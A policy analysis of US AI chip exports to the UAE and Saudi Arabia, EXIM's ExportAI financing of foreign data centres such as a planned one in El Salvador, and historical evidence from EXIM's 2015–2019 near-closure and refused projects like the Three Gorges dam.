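| Condition | Source | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Prevent diversion, follow US export law | Microsoft–G42 contract, 2024 | The text of the contract |
| Exclude Chinese customers | Microsoft's account of the same contract | How G42 checks customers and their owners |
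| Avoid Huawei equipment | Promises by G42 and Humain | Whether anyone audits them |
| Exclude Chinese technology and staff; keep logs; allow audits and US inspections | Terms that Chavez expected in the 2025 licences | Whether the final licences contain them |
| Meet "rigorous security and reporting requirements" | Commerce Department, November 2025 | The requirements themselves |
| Match investment in the UAE with investment in US AI infrastructure | US–UAE framework | How officials measure a match |

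The last condition is commercial and does not improve security. Mondaq's *BIS Eases Export Controls On The UAE* reports that the July approvals depended on the UAE reaffirming it.

G42 says its chips will operate under its own compliance system, the "Regulated Technology Environment", which it says is approved under Commerce Department guidelines (Khaleej Times, *US approves advanced AI chip sale to UAE company G42*, 2025). Soliman supports the exports but wants the US government to publish its requirements, partly so that chipmakers and data-centre operators know what they must do.

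### Evidence of compliance or breach

The best evidence of compliance is that G42 removed Huawei equipment, which is more than a promise. The July rule, which exempts G42 from licensing, is weaker evidence. It describes the UAE as a regional leader in controlling sensitive trade and notes that BIS keeps an export control officer there. The US government would have been less likely to grant the exemption if it had found serious breaches. But the rule also cites the UAE's help in a US military operation and more than $1 trillion of Emirati investment in the United States, and either could have been the reason for the exemption.

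Outsiders would struggle to detect a breach. Without delivery figures for G42 or Humain, they cannot compare imports with installed chips, as reporters did for Megaspeed. They also cannot tell whether a company has missed a reporting duty that the government has not published. NDTV Profit reports that in November 2025 some Trump administration officials were still worried about both countries' ties to Beijing and feared that the chips or AI systems could benefit China's military. That concern is not a finding that either company had broken its terms.

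### Huawei at the volumes the Gulf wanted

Huawei made too few chips to replace those in the UAE agreement. Even if the UAE had bought all 200,000 AI chips that Huawei was expected to make in 2025, the displacement rate would have been 0.4 by number of chips, and lower by computing power.

Whether Huawei could have matched the amounts that the United States authorised in November 2025 is less certain. Huawei's Egyptian bid suggests that about 2,000 Ascend chips do the work of a few hundred of Nvidia's best. If "a few hundred" means 500, it would take about 140,000 Ascends to match G42's 35,000 GB300s. That is 70 per cent of Huawei's estimated output for 2025, but less than the 160,000 chips that DeepSeek plans to install at one site. Huawei might have been able to fill such an order by late 2026 if it had made Chinese customers wait.

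The policy had clearer success against Huawei's other equipment. G42 removed Huawei products from its own systems, and Humain publicly promised not to buy them. Neither company would have had much reason to do so if American chips had been freely available, so conditional supply worked partly because of the threat of refusal.

If the United States had refused to allow the chip exports, G42 would have had options besides Huawei. It already had AI infrastructure in France and four US states, and could have invested more there. The US companies that expected 400,000 chips a year in the UAE could have used them elsewhere. Some of the investment might then have moved to countries with stricter oversight.

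### Did permission move frontier computing to the Gulf?

The critics are right that the number of chips matters, because 35,000 GB300s could perform 10²⁶ operations, the Diffusion Rule's threshold for a frontier model, in about five weeks. This assumes that a GB300 is at least as fast as a B200 and runs at 40 per cent of its peak speed.

Control over this computing varies by site. Chavez expects US companies to run the main AI systems at Stargate UAE, while G42 owns and operates the buildings. Humain is expected to fully own and run its Nvidia-based data centres, and Saudi officials want to use them to train national AI models. The concern about political accountability is therefore strongest for Humain's sites and for the chips that G42 runs itself.

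Allowing chip exports to the Gulf probably moved some computing there that US companies would otherwise have built elsewhere. Because no restriction caused that move, it does not count as displacement. Soliman argues that such projects add to the total computing power on the American side and help it outscale China's. The matching rule is meant to ensure that the United States gains capacity too. Aleria, for example, plans to put 8,640 Nvidia chips in the United States, and eventually 16,000. But matching money does not increase the supply of chips, so if Nvidia cannot fill every order, each chip sent to Abu Dhabi still leaves another buyer without one.

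### What the conditions leave out

The known conditions mainly concern diversion and the security of chips and data. They could give the US government some oversight of AI developers if inspectors can read logs showing who uses the machines. None of the public terms requires G42 or Humain to tell the United States what models they train or to test those models for dangerous abilities. The November rule abolished the Diffusion Rule's export control on model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. If G42 becomes a US company, the United States would have a stronger legal basis for supervising it.

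The public terms include no human rights conditions and no limit on surveillance, though Chavez hopes that partnerships of this kind can bring transparency and accountability to countries that are not democracies. The UAE's armed forces can import AI chips without a licence. The July rule also gives government agencies easier access to goods that the United States controls for "crime control" reasons, a category that includes police equipment. As in Egypt, a government that owns Nvidia chips can run surveillance software on them.

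The public terms also do not mention environmental review, although the Abu Dhabi campus at full size could use power equal to a quarter of the UAE's current demand, according to *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet* (Zanon, 2026).

Even on security, the conditions address only part of the risk. Drones hit two Amazon data centres in the UAE during the regional conflict of 2026, and Iran named the Abu Dhabi campus as a target. The UAE now plans to replace the single campus with smaller, hardened sites (Stan 2026, *The UAE is splitting up its $30bn AI data centre*). Rules against Chinese equipment and customers cannot protect the chips from such attacks, and they would have been much safer from them in Texas or France.

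## Public export finance for AI data centres

The Gulf states could pay for their data centres, so the United States negotiated with them mainly over chips. Governments with less money may need loans as well as chips, and since May 2026 the US Export-Import Bank (EXIM) has offered special terms to foreign buyers of American AI technology. If EXIM refused such a buyer, or lost its legal authority to lend, the project might go to a Chinese lender. EXIM's programme is too new to show whether this happens, but its rules show which projects a refusal could affect and which conditions a borrower would avoid by borrowing elsewhere.

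### The American AI Exports Program

President Trump created the program on 23 July 2025 with Executive Order 14320. The order directs the Commerce Department to promote complete packages of American AI technology, partly so that other countries depend less on technology from US adversaries.

The International Trade Administration's *American AI Exports Program; Call for Proposals for Pre-Set Consortia* (2026) sets out the conditions. A group of companies must offer something in each of five layers: hardware and cloud services, data preparation, AI models, cybersecurity, and applications. An American company must normally lead the group. No member, subcontractor or local partner may be based in China or another "country of concern", or have majority owners there. The Commerce Department presumes that a package has enough American content if US manufacturing accounts for at least 51 per cent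 of the value of its hardware, though it can accept less.

Packages that Commerce designates go into a catalogue that US officials promote to foreign buyers. Their sellers may also get faster licence reviews and referrals to federal lenders, but designation guarantees neither a licence nor a loan. Companies submitted 78 applications, and Commerce designated 33 groups in November 2026, according to The Free Press Journal's *Microsoft, IBM, Snowflake Among Firms Led By Indian American CEOs Selected*. Since 30 November, companies have also been able to submit a package for a particular foreign deal, with only the layers that deal needs. This route suits export credit better, because EXIM lends for specific purchases.

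### What EXIM can finance

EXIM's board approved the ExportAI Initiative on 21 May 2026 (Caldwell, 2026, *Agency Approves ExportAI Initiative in Trump Tech Dominance Push*). EXIM now calls it ExportSI, in line with the government's switch to the term "super intelligence". It covers chips, servers, cooling equipment and other data-centre technology, as well as AI models, cybersecurity and software.

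EXIM offers insurance and loan guarantees for medium-term deals, and guarantees and direct loans for long-term ones. Nextgov/FCW's *Export-Import Bank set to consider framework backing US AI exports* gives cloud systems and cybersecurity tools as examples of shorter deals, and the construction of a foreign data centre as an example of a long one. EXIM's direct loans can run for up to 15 years, according to Infobae's *El Banco de Exportación e Importación de Estados Unidos inicia operaciones* (2026). Private lenders allow about five years on chips. A 15-year loan would outlast the first set of processors, so EXIM would need security other than the chips, such as a promise of repayment from the buyer's government.

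The main new benefit is a looser rule on foreign content. AI servers contain many parts made in Asia, and EXIM will now count some of that foreign content when calculating how much it can finance. In EXIM's example, this adds more than $80 million, or roughly one-third, to its support, which implies a rise from about $240 million to about $320 million. Under the earlier rules in EXIM's *SUB-51% U.S. CONTENT CRITERIA*, a deal with less than 51 per cent American content had to meet at least one of seven tests, such as a substantial benefit to the US industrial base.

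Exporters also submit a simpler statement instead of a detailed certificate of content. This should speed up deals, though EXIM may know less about where the parts come from. Only technologies that Commerce has designated qualify for the looser content rule.

Alper and Nellis of Reuters, who saw a summary of the plan before the vote, reported that Commerce must approve any licence needed for sensitive technology, such as Nvidia's advanced chips, before EXIM can sign a financing deal. A buyer that cannot get a required licence therefore cannot get EXIM credit. If EXIM refuses to lend, the buyer may still import the chips with other financing.

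### Environmental and social review

EXIM's *Environmental and Social Due Diligence Procedures and Guidelines* (2013) apply to AI data centres as they do to other projects. EXIM screens applications that would expose it to a loss of more than $10 million, but reviews only those for a "project", meaning an undertaking at an identified location. It generally exempts short-term credit, and it reviews medium-term deals only if they could affect a sensitive area such as a wetland or national park. Some invented purchases show the difference:

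| Purchase | Likely review |
|---|---|
| Cybersecurity software on one year's credit | None |
| $15 million of servers for an existing data centre, with a medium-term guarantee | Only if the work could affect a sensitive area |
| New data centre on the public grid, with a long-term loan | Probably category B: an objective evaluation of the risks, but no full impact assessment |
| New data centre with its own 200 MW gas plant, with a long-term loan | Probably category A: a full impact assessment that the public can read |

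The third and fourth rows differ because EXIM also considers facilities that a project depends on. Its examples of category A projects include thermal power plants above 140 MW but not data centres. A large campus that buys its electricity from the grid may therefore get a lighter review than a smaller one that generates its own.

The emissions rules have a similar gap. EXIM publishes a project's expected greenhouse gas emissions only if the project itself will emit more than 25,000 tonnes a year, and a data centre that runs on grid power emits little on site. A separate annual reporting requirement includes emissions from purchased power, but applies only from 100,000 tonnes a year. On a grid that emits half a tonne per megawatt-hour, a data centre would reach that level at a constant demand of about 23 MW.

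In *Evaluation of EXIM's Environmental Effects Consideration* (2025), EXIM's inspector general called the bank's environmental guidelines outdated because the board had last revised them in 2013, apart from a recent change on coal. The evaluation also found that EXIM had no policy on who should act if a project stopped meeting the guidelines after approval. Some officials disagreed about whether the board could refuse a project on environmental grounds if it met the guidelines.

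### Checks on the buyer and the use of the AI

EXIM's environmental and social guidelines are poorly suited to judging how a customer will use AI. They define social impacts as narrowly as the OECD's Common Approaches do, which would exclude effects on people whom police track using a distant data centre. The separate human-rights screening in the Common Approaches gives EXIM a better reason to ask about such uses.

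Commerce looks more closely at use. Its International Trade Administration lists the end use and end user among the national-security factors it weighs when it designates a package. But a package can enter the catalogue before it has a buyer, and in that case the government can examine the customer only later, for example when it considers a licence. National-security reviewers are also more likely to ask whether China could gain access than how the customer treats its own citizens.

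Each package must describe how it protects its software and AI systems, and which American or comparable cybersecurity standards it follows. The IFP wanted the government to go further and set minimum requirements for customer checks, cybersecurity and smuggling prevention in any package that gives a foreign country direct access to a lot of advanced computing. These would strengthen the program's protections against diversion and security breaches, but would not limit a government's surveillance of its own population.

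### A state data centre in El Salvador

In February 2026 the US embassy in El Salvador announced that EXIM was open for long-term lending to the country's public sector. Ben Black, chief executive of a second US lender, the International Development Finance Corporation (DFC), later visited the country. The DFC makes loans, guarantees debts, buys shares and insures investors against political risk. Black had told Congress in July that the DFC had $205 billion to invest and that one of its aims was to keep China's digital infrastructure programme from becoming established, according to Infobae's *La Corporación Financiera de Desarrollo Internacional de EE.UU. apunta a El Salvador* (2026).

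On 16 November, the day BIS released its rule on rented computing, Commerce designated a group led by the computer maker Dell to offer AI infrastructure to El Salvador. Revista E&N's *El Salvador* points out that the catalogue did not specify the equipment, its computing power or which institutions would use it. As of 19 November, the magazine had found no purchase contract or working installation.

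By early December, EXIM and the DFC were discussing finance for a data centre that the Salvadoran state would own, but neither had committed any money, according to Revista E&N's *EE.UU. considera financiar centros de datos en El Salvador*. A Salvadoran official said construction could start in the first half of 2027 if the finance came through, but could not yet say how large the investment would be. Another official described plans to use geothermal energy and solar panels made in Ohio.

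Infobae's *Estados Unidos impulsa un proyecto de inteligencia artificial* (2026) lists coordinating public security, digitising hospital records and managing tax collection among the planned uses. EXIM could therefore finance computers that handle police records. Under its 2013 guidelines, it would probably study the geothermal plant more closely than the police software.

The offer appeals to El Salvador because data and models would stay under the state's control. That control also makes American oversight harder. The IFP argues that a US company running a cloud service abroad can check its customers, keep basic records of use and cut off access, but loses visibility and control if it sells the hardware outright. Dell might keep some influence through technical support, but the terms are not public.

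Revista E&N names no Chinese rival for the project. If EXIM turned it down, El Salvador could also look for another lender and buy the same American equipment. El Salvador is not one of the five countries for which BIS began in November to require a licence whoever the tenant is. If it found another lender, only the lender would change, and the damage would depend on how carefully the new one reviewed the project.

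### The threat to tax data centres abroad

President Trump's own statements cast doubt on this policy. On 20 November he said US technology companies that build AI data centres abroad would face "a tremendous tax", AP reported. He gave no details about how the tax would work and said he had not yet told his officials. He also said he would not allow Google's planned $15 billion investment in Finland, according to the BBC, as cited in TechRadar's *'We're going to keep it all in this country'*. The threat had not become policy when TechRadar reported it.

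Trump justified the tax by saying of the data centres that "China will take all of them". This is almost the reverse of the case for ExportAI, which assumes that China will win foreign markets if American companies do not. He did not explain how China would take the centres. If he meant that Chinese companies would rent them, the November rule already restricts that. A physical takeover is hard to imagine in Finland, a NATO member.

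A tax could cause some of the loss to China that Trump said he wanted to prevent. Foreign customers would still need computing. Some could use data centres in the United States, but the IFP notes that many governments restrict the movement of data across borders, so others would need a local operator, which might buy American or Chinese equipment. In either case, the US government would usually have less oversight of AI developers than if Google or Microsoft ran the centre.

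The data centre in El Salvador might escape such a tax because the state would own it, and Dell and Nvidia would be selling equipment rather than building their own campus. Trump's brief remarks leave this unclear, and an American exporter might hesitate to sign a long contract until they are clarified.

### What other public lenders would ask

A Chinese lender could easily finance a project of this size. *US Exim Bank faces December renewal deadline* (Fitzgerald, 2026) puts EXIM's total exposure at $34.8 billion, about one twenty-sixth of the Chinese insurer Sinosure's in 2022.

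A Chinese lender has not committed to carrying out the reviews in the Common Approaches. It might still follow its own policies or the host country's laws, so it would not necessarily review a particular data centre less carefully. A fair comparison would need the loan agreement and any assessment that came with it.

The larger difference may be in the equipment, since Chinese export credit would probably come with Chinese hardware. The IFP expects China to compete in smaller markets by offering a modest number of chips together with other digital infrastructure. Huawei made Egypt an offer of this kind, and accepting a similar one would raise the same concerns about security and human rights.

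Japanese, Korean and European agencies are a much less worrying alternative, because those in OECD countries have also adopted the Common Approaches, as EXIM's *Supporting Environmentally Beneficial U.S. Exports* notes. EXIM's inspector general also found that EXIM's policy, apart from its outdated parts, was generally in line with those of its OECD counterparts. An agency that had kept up with the later revisions could be somewhat stricter than EXIM.

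However, these agencies could not replace EXIM in every project. A Japanese or German agency would have more reason to support its own country's power and cooling equipment than American processors. A buyer might have to combine several public loans or pay for the chips in some other way.

### Which borrowers depend on public credit

Most AI data centres would go ahead without help from EXIM. EXIM and the DFC together have about $305 billion to commit over six years, according to the IFP, while the largest US cloud companies were expected to invest $650 billion in AI in 2026 alone. Spread evenly, the public money comes to about $51 billion a year, or 8 per cent of the private figure, and it also has to cover energy, transport and other industries.

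AI is likely to get only a small part of the US Export-Import Bank's (EXIM's) lending. Fitzgerald reports that EXIM approved $8.7 billion in the 2025 financial year and that mining accounted for 40 per cent of its exposure. The Next Web's *Trump administration moves to underwrite US AI exports* reports that EXIM has over $100 billion of unused lending capacity. But EXIM's leaders have suggested they might put up to all of that into energy and critical minerals, according to the IFP.

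Public credit matters most to governments and local companies that have no large cloud company as a tenant. El Salvador, for example, received $218 million in net foreign direct investment in the first quarter of 2026, 40 per cent less than a year earlier. An Egyptian executive estimated that a 20 MW AI data centre would cost at least $600 million, which is more than eight months of investment in El Salvador at that rate. A smaller government system would cost less, but it too would earn little from outside customers to repay a commercial loan.

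These borrowers are also the ones Huawei could most easily supply, because their orders are small. The displacement rate could therefore be high among projects that depend on EXIM even if it were close to zero for AI construction as a whole.

The IFP recommends concentrating export finance on countries where American and Chinese companies are competing, such as Brazil, Egypt and Indonesia, instead of the Gulf or the European Union. A government-owned data centre in any of these three would need a licence for advanced chips. The buyer could have an attractive offer of American credit but be unable to use it until the licence was granted, which would give a Chinese competitor time to make its own offer.

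Projects can stall for reasons other than a lack of credit. A 1 GW data centre that Microsoft and G42 planned in Kenya has reportedly stalled, and the IFP cites it as a warning against building more than local customers need. If EXIM had refused to finance a project like that, the project's failure would be weak evidence of the refusal's effect.

EXIM's launch announcement (2026) and the press reports on ExportAI describe no AI project that the bank has refused, so they provide no case from which to calculate a displacement rate. Outsiders may also have trouble finding refusals. Officials told EXIM's inspector general that applicants that seem unable to meet the environmental guidelines may withdraw before the board votes, so a list of board decisions would not include them.

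### The charter deadline

EXIM's charter, the law that authorises it to operate, expires on 31 December 2026. In February, senators Kevin Cramer and Mark Warner proposed renewing it and raising the bank's lending ceiling from $135 billion to $205 billion. Cramer said Trump was "all in" on the extra funding, according to Miningmx's *US lawmakers to push for $70bn critical minerals boost*. But members of both parties object to spending taxpayers' money on corporations, and some progressive Democrats have concerns about the climate and human rights. On 1 December, Fitzgerald reported that Congress still had to decide whether to extend the bank's authority or let it close.

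The deadline could matter for El Salvador even if Congress renews the charter only a few months late. Construction is meant to begin in the first half of 2027, and EXIM had not committed any money by early December. If EXIM could not make new loans in January, El Salvador's government would have to wait or find another lender.

The DFC would be an obvious replacement, since it is already in the talks and has its own legal authority. It has also begun to invest in digital infrastructure elsewhere. In September 2026 its board approved more than $8 billion of new investments, including a stake in WIOCC, which provides digital infrastructure in Africa, according to ANI's *US International Development Finance Corporation announces more than $8 bn in investments*. If the DFC took over the Salvadoran loan, the project would still answer to the US government.

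EXIM can refuse to finance a data centre because of its emissions or its risk of default and still lend to a better one. But if its charter lapsed, it would have to turn away careful and careless borrowers alike, and its foreign competitors would know that every American exporter had lost the same source of support.

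## The near-closure of the US Export-Import Bank, 2015 to 2019

Congress let EXIM's charter lapse once before the 2026 deadline, in 2015, and the bank could not approve large loans for the next four years. That period is the closest thing to an experiment on withdrawing export credit, because agencies in Europe, Canada and Asia stayed open and could take the business.

The near-closure affected careful and careless borrowers alike, so it was not a safeguard. It is evidence of how much business a country loses when its public lender withdraws and who replaces that lender, but we can't use it to determine whether harmful projects escape review.

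### How EXIM stopped lending

EXIM's charter lapsed on 1 July 2015, for the first time since the bank was founded in 1934. On 20 July the board lost its quorum, the minimum number of directors it needs to approve larger loans. The charter lapse ended long before the board regained its quorum in 2019. Richard Shelby, the Republican chair of the Senate Banking Committee, had opposed all of President Obama's nominees to the board.

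Over those four years EXIM's new financing was 84 per cent lower than before, although applications held steady. By the time the board could act again, $40 billion of applications had accumulated. Some of these applicants had presumably waited for EXIM, and others may also have been looking for a different lender.

The closure is useful as evidence because it came from a dispute between Republicans and the Obama administration that had little to do with how any exporter was performing. If Congress had closed EXIM because its clients were already failing, a later fall in their sales would prove little about the closure's effect.

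### How the main study makes its comparison

Two earlier studies had reached opposite conclusions about whether EXIM raises US exports. Matray, Müller and colleagues (2025), in *EXIM's Exit*, tried to settle the question using the closure. They obtained EXIM's lending records through a freedom-of-information request and combined them with trade data on about 5,000 products and 220 destinations.

For each product they calculated how much US exporters had relied on EXIM:

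dependence = EXIM financing in 2007–2010 ÷ US exports of the product in 2007–2010.

They then compared the growth since 2014 in US exports of each product to each destination with the growth in exports of the same product to the same place from nine similar countries, including Germany, Japan and the United Kingdom. This removes the effect of changes in demand, because if Indonesia builds fewer power stations, it buys fewer turbines from everyone. It also removes anything that affects all US exports equally, such as a stronger dollar. If EXIM mattered, US exports should have fallen behind most in the products that depended on it most.

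The comparison is valid only if no other event in mid-2015 hurt American exporters specifically and affected EXIM-dependent products more than others. The data support this assumption. Exports of EXIM-dependent products did not diverge from exports of other products before 2015, and they began to fall right after the closure. The tariff dispute with China did not start until 2018. Leaving out any one group of products changed the results little.

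### What American exporters lost

Each dollar of lost EXIM financing reduced US exports by about $4.50. The 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about $1.40 to $7.60, so the direction of the effect is much clearer than its size. Exports of the 25 per cent of products that depended most on EXIM fell by about 6 per cent relative to other products.

Matray and colleagues attribute the large multiple to exporters' need for cash while they wait for foreign customers to pay. Exporters need roughly 20 to 25 cents for each dollar of sales, so a dollar of credit can support $4 to $5 of exports. This explanation fits short-term credit well but is less convincing for a long loan that finances a foreign buyer's single large purchase, because such a loan covers much of the price.

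The researchers also compared individual companies. Among US firms shipping the same product to the same country by sea, those that EXIM had supported exported 17 per cent less than the others after the closure. For companies listed on the stock market, they compared EXIM's clients with other exporters in the same industry:

| Outcome, 2015–2019 | Difference from comparison firms | 95% confidence interval |
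|---|---|---|
| Total revenue | −12% | −5% to −19% |
| Buildings and equipment | −14% | −5% to −23% |
| Intangible capital, such as know-how | −19% | −10% to −28% |
| Jobs | −10% | −4% to −16% |
| Profit margin | No measurable change | |

These losses are relative, so a client could have grown during the closure, but more slowly than the firms it was compared with. The estimate also depends on the comparison group, and the gap in revenue is 17 per cent when that group includes all listed firms. An earlier version of the study, by Kabir, Matray and colleagues (2024), put the gap at 18 per cent.

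The 12 per cent figure holds up when the researchers leave out the ten firms that relied most on EXIM, including Boeing. Firms that had received the largest loans lost about 10 percentage points more revenue than EXIM's other clients. One would expect this if the missing quorum was the cause, since only the larger loans needed the board's approval.

### Which firms could not replace the money

Some EXIM clients managed much better than others, even though EXIM requires applicants to show that they could not get private finance. The most indebted third of firms cut their investment by 16 percentage points more than EXIM's other clients. Firms that paid low dividends, another sign of tight finances, cut theirs by 10 points more than the rest.

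At the other extreme, firms that earned little from extra capital barely changed their investment. EXIM's credit had probably been a convenience for them, as its critics had long argued.

For each dollar of EXIM financing lost, exports to countries that companies regarded as risky fell by about $2 more than exports to safer ones. The gap was similar between countries with little private lending and those with more. Commercial banks are least likely to replace a public guarantee for buyers in these countries. A government in a poor country that wants its own AI data centre would probably have the same difficulty replacing one.

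Private banks might have lent more if they had known how long EXIM's near-closure would last. A bank has little reason to build an export-lending business if the government may return to the market within months. Matray and colleagues doubt that this uncertainty explains much, because the near-closure lasted for years. But the banks could not have known that in 2015, so a permanent closure might attract more private money than this one did.

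### Where the foreign buyers went

The study tracks American exporters but not their foreign customers. A buyer who lost EXIM's support might have bought a German turbine, postponed the power station or cancelled it. US exports fall in all three cases, but only the German purchase is displacement.

The main estimate cannot separate lost American sales from rivals' gains. Suppose American and German firms each sell $100 million of turbines to a country. In one case, American sales fall to $94 million and German sales stay the same. In another, American sales fall to $96 million and German sales rise to $102 million. The gap between the two exporters is $6 million in both cases, but the displacement rate, the share of lost American sales that rivals replace, is zero in the first and one half in the second. If rivals did gain, the study also overstates what the United States lost.

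The comparison among American firms avoids this problem because it includes no foreign exporters. It gives a similar result, about $5 of lost exports for each dollar of financing, which suggests that gains by the nine comparison countries did not produce most of the effect. This does not rule out large gains elsewhere, because China, France, Italy and Canada are not among the nine, and a sale that moved to one of them would look the same in the data as a sale that was never made.

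Researchers could use the trade data for a more direct test by adding up each country's imports of an EXIM-dependent product from all sources. If the total held steady while the American share fell, other suppliers had replaced the American ones. If the total fell by as much as American sales did, the buyers had gone without.

The study shows that other lenders did not fully replace EXIM for American goods. If commercial banks had taken over the loans on similar terms, exports would have recovered, but they stayed low until 2019. Any large displacement must therefore have involved buyers changing suppliers, or at least suppliers changing where they made their goods.

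### General Electric's search for another lender

General Electric (GE) kept its customers but proposed to move some production to countries that offered them export finance. On 15 September 2015 GE (2015) announced that France's export credit agency, COFACE, would provide a line of credit for its power projects. In exchange, according to Reuters' *GE to move turbine jobs to Europe, China* (2015), GE would make heavy-duty gas turbines in Belfort, in eastern France, and move 400 jobs there. Another 100 jobs would go from Texas to Hungary and China, where customers could also get export finance.

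The Washington Times (2015) reported that GE said it had $11 billion of projects that needed such finance, and that the French credit would support turbine sales to Indonesia and other countries. Two weeks later GE announced an engine plant in Canada that would have 350 jobs and give it access to Canadian export finance, according to *GE to Build New State-Of-The-Art Engine Plant in Canada* (Kellner, 2015), an article on the company's own website.

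These were plans, and GE had a reason to publicise them because Congress was still arguing over whether to revive EXIM. Bangor Daily News (2015) reported that the plants in Maine, South Carolina and New York would lose the work to France only if GE won the contracts. The Los Angeles Times' *GE says it may move up to 500 jobs overseas* (2015) also described the move as a possibility.

If GE did win a contract with French credit, the power station went ahead and the displacement rate for that project was 1. But France, Hungary and Canada are OECD countries and had to follow much the same rules as the United States on loan terms and on environmental and social review. China, the only other country GE named, is not bound by those rules, and it was to share 100 of the 850 jobs with Hungary. The United States stood to lose factory work, but the buyer would get a similar turbine after a similar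 review.

GE could offer a foreign government hundreds of jobs in return for credit, which most exporters cannot do. GE, Boeing and Caterpillar received the bulk of EXIM's loans, according to the trade site Manufacturing.net's *GE: 500 Jobs Could Move Overseas* (2015). A small firm with one factory in Ohio could not make France the same offer, which may partly explain why the average EXIM client lost so much.

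Boeing blamed concerns about EXIM financing for hundreds of layoffs in its satellite division and suggested it might move some operations abroad. Its airline customers probably had more choice of financing, because a lender can repossess an aircraft and lease it to another airline. Matray and colleagues get the same results when they exclude Boeing, so aircraft do not explain the wider losses.

### EXIM's own account

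EXIM's chairman, John Jovanovic, describes the damage in stronger terms. In the bank's *Report to the U.S. Congress on Global Export Credit Competition* for 2025, he writes that its lending "fell to zero" during earlier lapses and took years to recover. He warns that another lapse would create immediate openings for foreign competitors, and that $71 billion of pending deals and about 45,000 American jobs depend on a timely renewal.

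EXIM has an interest in making this argument because it is asking Congress to keep it open. Its lending fell by 84 per cent over the four years, though it may have reached zero in the months without a charter. In his letter, Jovanovic does not name any deal that a competitor took during the closure. The $71 billion is an upper limit on what a new lapse could cost, since some of those buyers would wait and others would find different finance, as happened after 2015.

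### How large the other lenders are

Whether a refused borrower finds a less careful public lender depends heavily on China. In *The Geopolitics of Industrial Policy*, Matray and colleagues assembled data on export credit from 1956 to 2024. OECD governments do not publish how much they lend to each borrower, so the researchers estimated it by subtracting aid and other known items from total official flows. For China, they used AidData's records of individual loans. In these data, China was lending more than all OECD countries combined by the mid-2010s.

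EXIM's estimate is much smaller, with Chinese medium- and long-term export credit peaking at about $39 billion in 2018, half of what members of the OECD Arrangement provided that year. In 2025 China's total was $23.5 billion, less than Italy's $26.4 billion and more than France's $19.8 billion. EXIM itself lent $5.1 billion.

Much of the disagreement comes from what each source counts. The OECD data behind the first comparison cover only loans to developing countries, whereas EXIM's figures also include rich countries, and cruise ships account for most of Italy's recent growth. EXIM also puts finance for Chinese investments abroad in a separate category, worth roughly another $24 billion in 2025. Both sources estimate the Chinese figures because China's agencies do not report them.

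By EXIM's figures, Arrangement members other than the United States provide about four-fifths of the export credit available from foreign agencies, which suggests that a typical replacement for EXIM would follow similar rules. In the poorest countries, however, the replacement would more likely be China, which provides nearly all long-term export credit there, according to Matray and colleagues.

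China's lending had been rising quickly since about 2005, so its growth was not a response to EXIM's closure. The loans also went largely to countries other than those Western agencies favoured. Between 2000 and 2020, 61 of 181 borrowing countries received export credit only from the West. A Chinese loan could most easily replace an American one in countries that already borrow from both China and the West, such as Brazil, Vietnam, Malaysia and Indonesia (a market for GE's turbines).

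Chinese finance may also be shifting to forms that the export credit figures leave out. EXIM reports that as lending by China's agencies declined after 2018, Chinese state-owned companies did more deals abroad in fields such as AI, semiconductors and telecoms, using their own money or loans from state-owned banks. The number of these deals more than doubled between 2018 and 2019 and has since averaged about 50 a year. EXIM includes Huawei in this group, although it is private, because it does so many such deals. If Huawei financed its own sale of a data centre to a foreign government, the deal could replace an American export credit without appearing in either count.

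## Three Gorges, Ilisu and Mozambique LNG: projects that lost export credit

Even when an export credit agency is open, it can refuse or abandon a single project because of the damage the project would do or because the project has become too risky. Such a refusal is closer than EXIM's closure to the case critics describe, in which a refused project finds a less careful lender. Three large examples are the Three Gorges dam in China, which EXIM turned down in 1996, the Ilisu dam in Turkey, which three European agencies left in 2009, and the Mozambique LNG gas project, which Britain and the Netherlands left in 2025.

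### Why EXIM declined the Three Gorges dam

China began building the Three Gorges dam on the Yangtze in 1994 to generate electricity, control floods and let larger ships travel upstream. The reservoir would be more than 600 kilometres long, and up to 1.3 million people would have to move. American manufacturers hoped to sell turbines, generators and construction machinery. They asked EXIM for letters of interest, which it issues after a preliminary review of projects seeking long-term loans or guarantees.

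In September 1995 the White House urged EXIM to stay out of the project. A National Security Council memo mentioned legal difficulties, according to the Los Angeles Times (1995). Lowenstein's *Financing China's mega-dam* adds that the council doubted whether the dam made economic sense and whether China could pay for it. EXIM was free to ignore this advice. On 30 May 1996 its acting president, Martin Kamarck, announced that the dam was "inconsistent with the Export-Import Bank's environmental guidelines", as quoted in the campaign newsletter Three Gorges Probe (*Canada now sole supporter of world's riskiest and most destructive dam project*, 1996).

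Those guidelines were about a year old, and no other export credit agency had any. China could also still seek EXIM's support after the refusal. According to GAO's *Export Credit Agencies* (2003), a report by the audit office of the US Congress, EXIM wrote in July 1996 to explain what information it needed to judge whether the damage could be reduced. The project's sponsors never sent it, and they had other agencies to turn to.

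### The agencies behind the winning bids

In August 1997 China divided an order worth about $1 billion, for the first 14 of 26 planned generating units, among three groups of companies. General Electric's Canadian subsidiary, Siemens and Voith together won six complete units. GEC-Alsthom won eight turbines, and ABB and Kvaerner won the eight matching generators. Each bidder had to arrange finance that China's State Development Bank would accept, and the offer had to stay open for a year without a fee. These terms put manufacturers without export credit at a disadvantage, regardless of the quality of their turbines.

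| Country | Reported support for Three Gorges | First environmental policy of its agency |
|---|---|---|
| Canada | $12.5 million for a computer system, then $153 million for General Electric Canada's turbines and generators | 1999 |
| Germany | $71 million in export credits alongside $200 million in commercial loans (1997), and a guarantee of DM 97 million for transformers (1999) | 2001 |
| France | Backing for GEC-Alsthom's bid, amount unknown | 1999 |
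| Switzerland | ABB applied for $280 million of insurance | Not in GAO's comparison |

Probe International (1998), a campaign group, collected the Canadian amounts from trade journals, press reports and letters because the Canadian agency would not disclose them. China Economic Review lists the agency behind each bid, and Inter Press Service reported ABB's application. Three Gorges Probe's *Controversial dam supported* (1999) reports the last German guarantee.

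Another campaign group, ECA Watch (2007), gives much higher totals of up to $833 million for Germany and almost $300 million for Switzerland. With the Canadian loans, they come to about $1.3 billion, more than the whole turbine order. Lowenstein reported in 1997 that China expected $600 million in export credits by the end of that year. ECA Watch's higher figures may include later orders, or guarantees the agencies offered for losing bids.

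ECA Watch also quotes a vice-president of the Canadian engineering firm Agra: "When the Americans pulled back, Canada very smartly stepped in." The remark fits the turbine order better than Agra's own contract. General Electric, an American company, won its share of the turbine order through Canada with Canadian credit, and in 2015 it proposed doing much the same with other products. Agra's contract was for the computer system. Canada's agency approved the credit for that system in January 1996, four months before EXIM refused, so the refusal did not move the sale to Canada.

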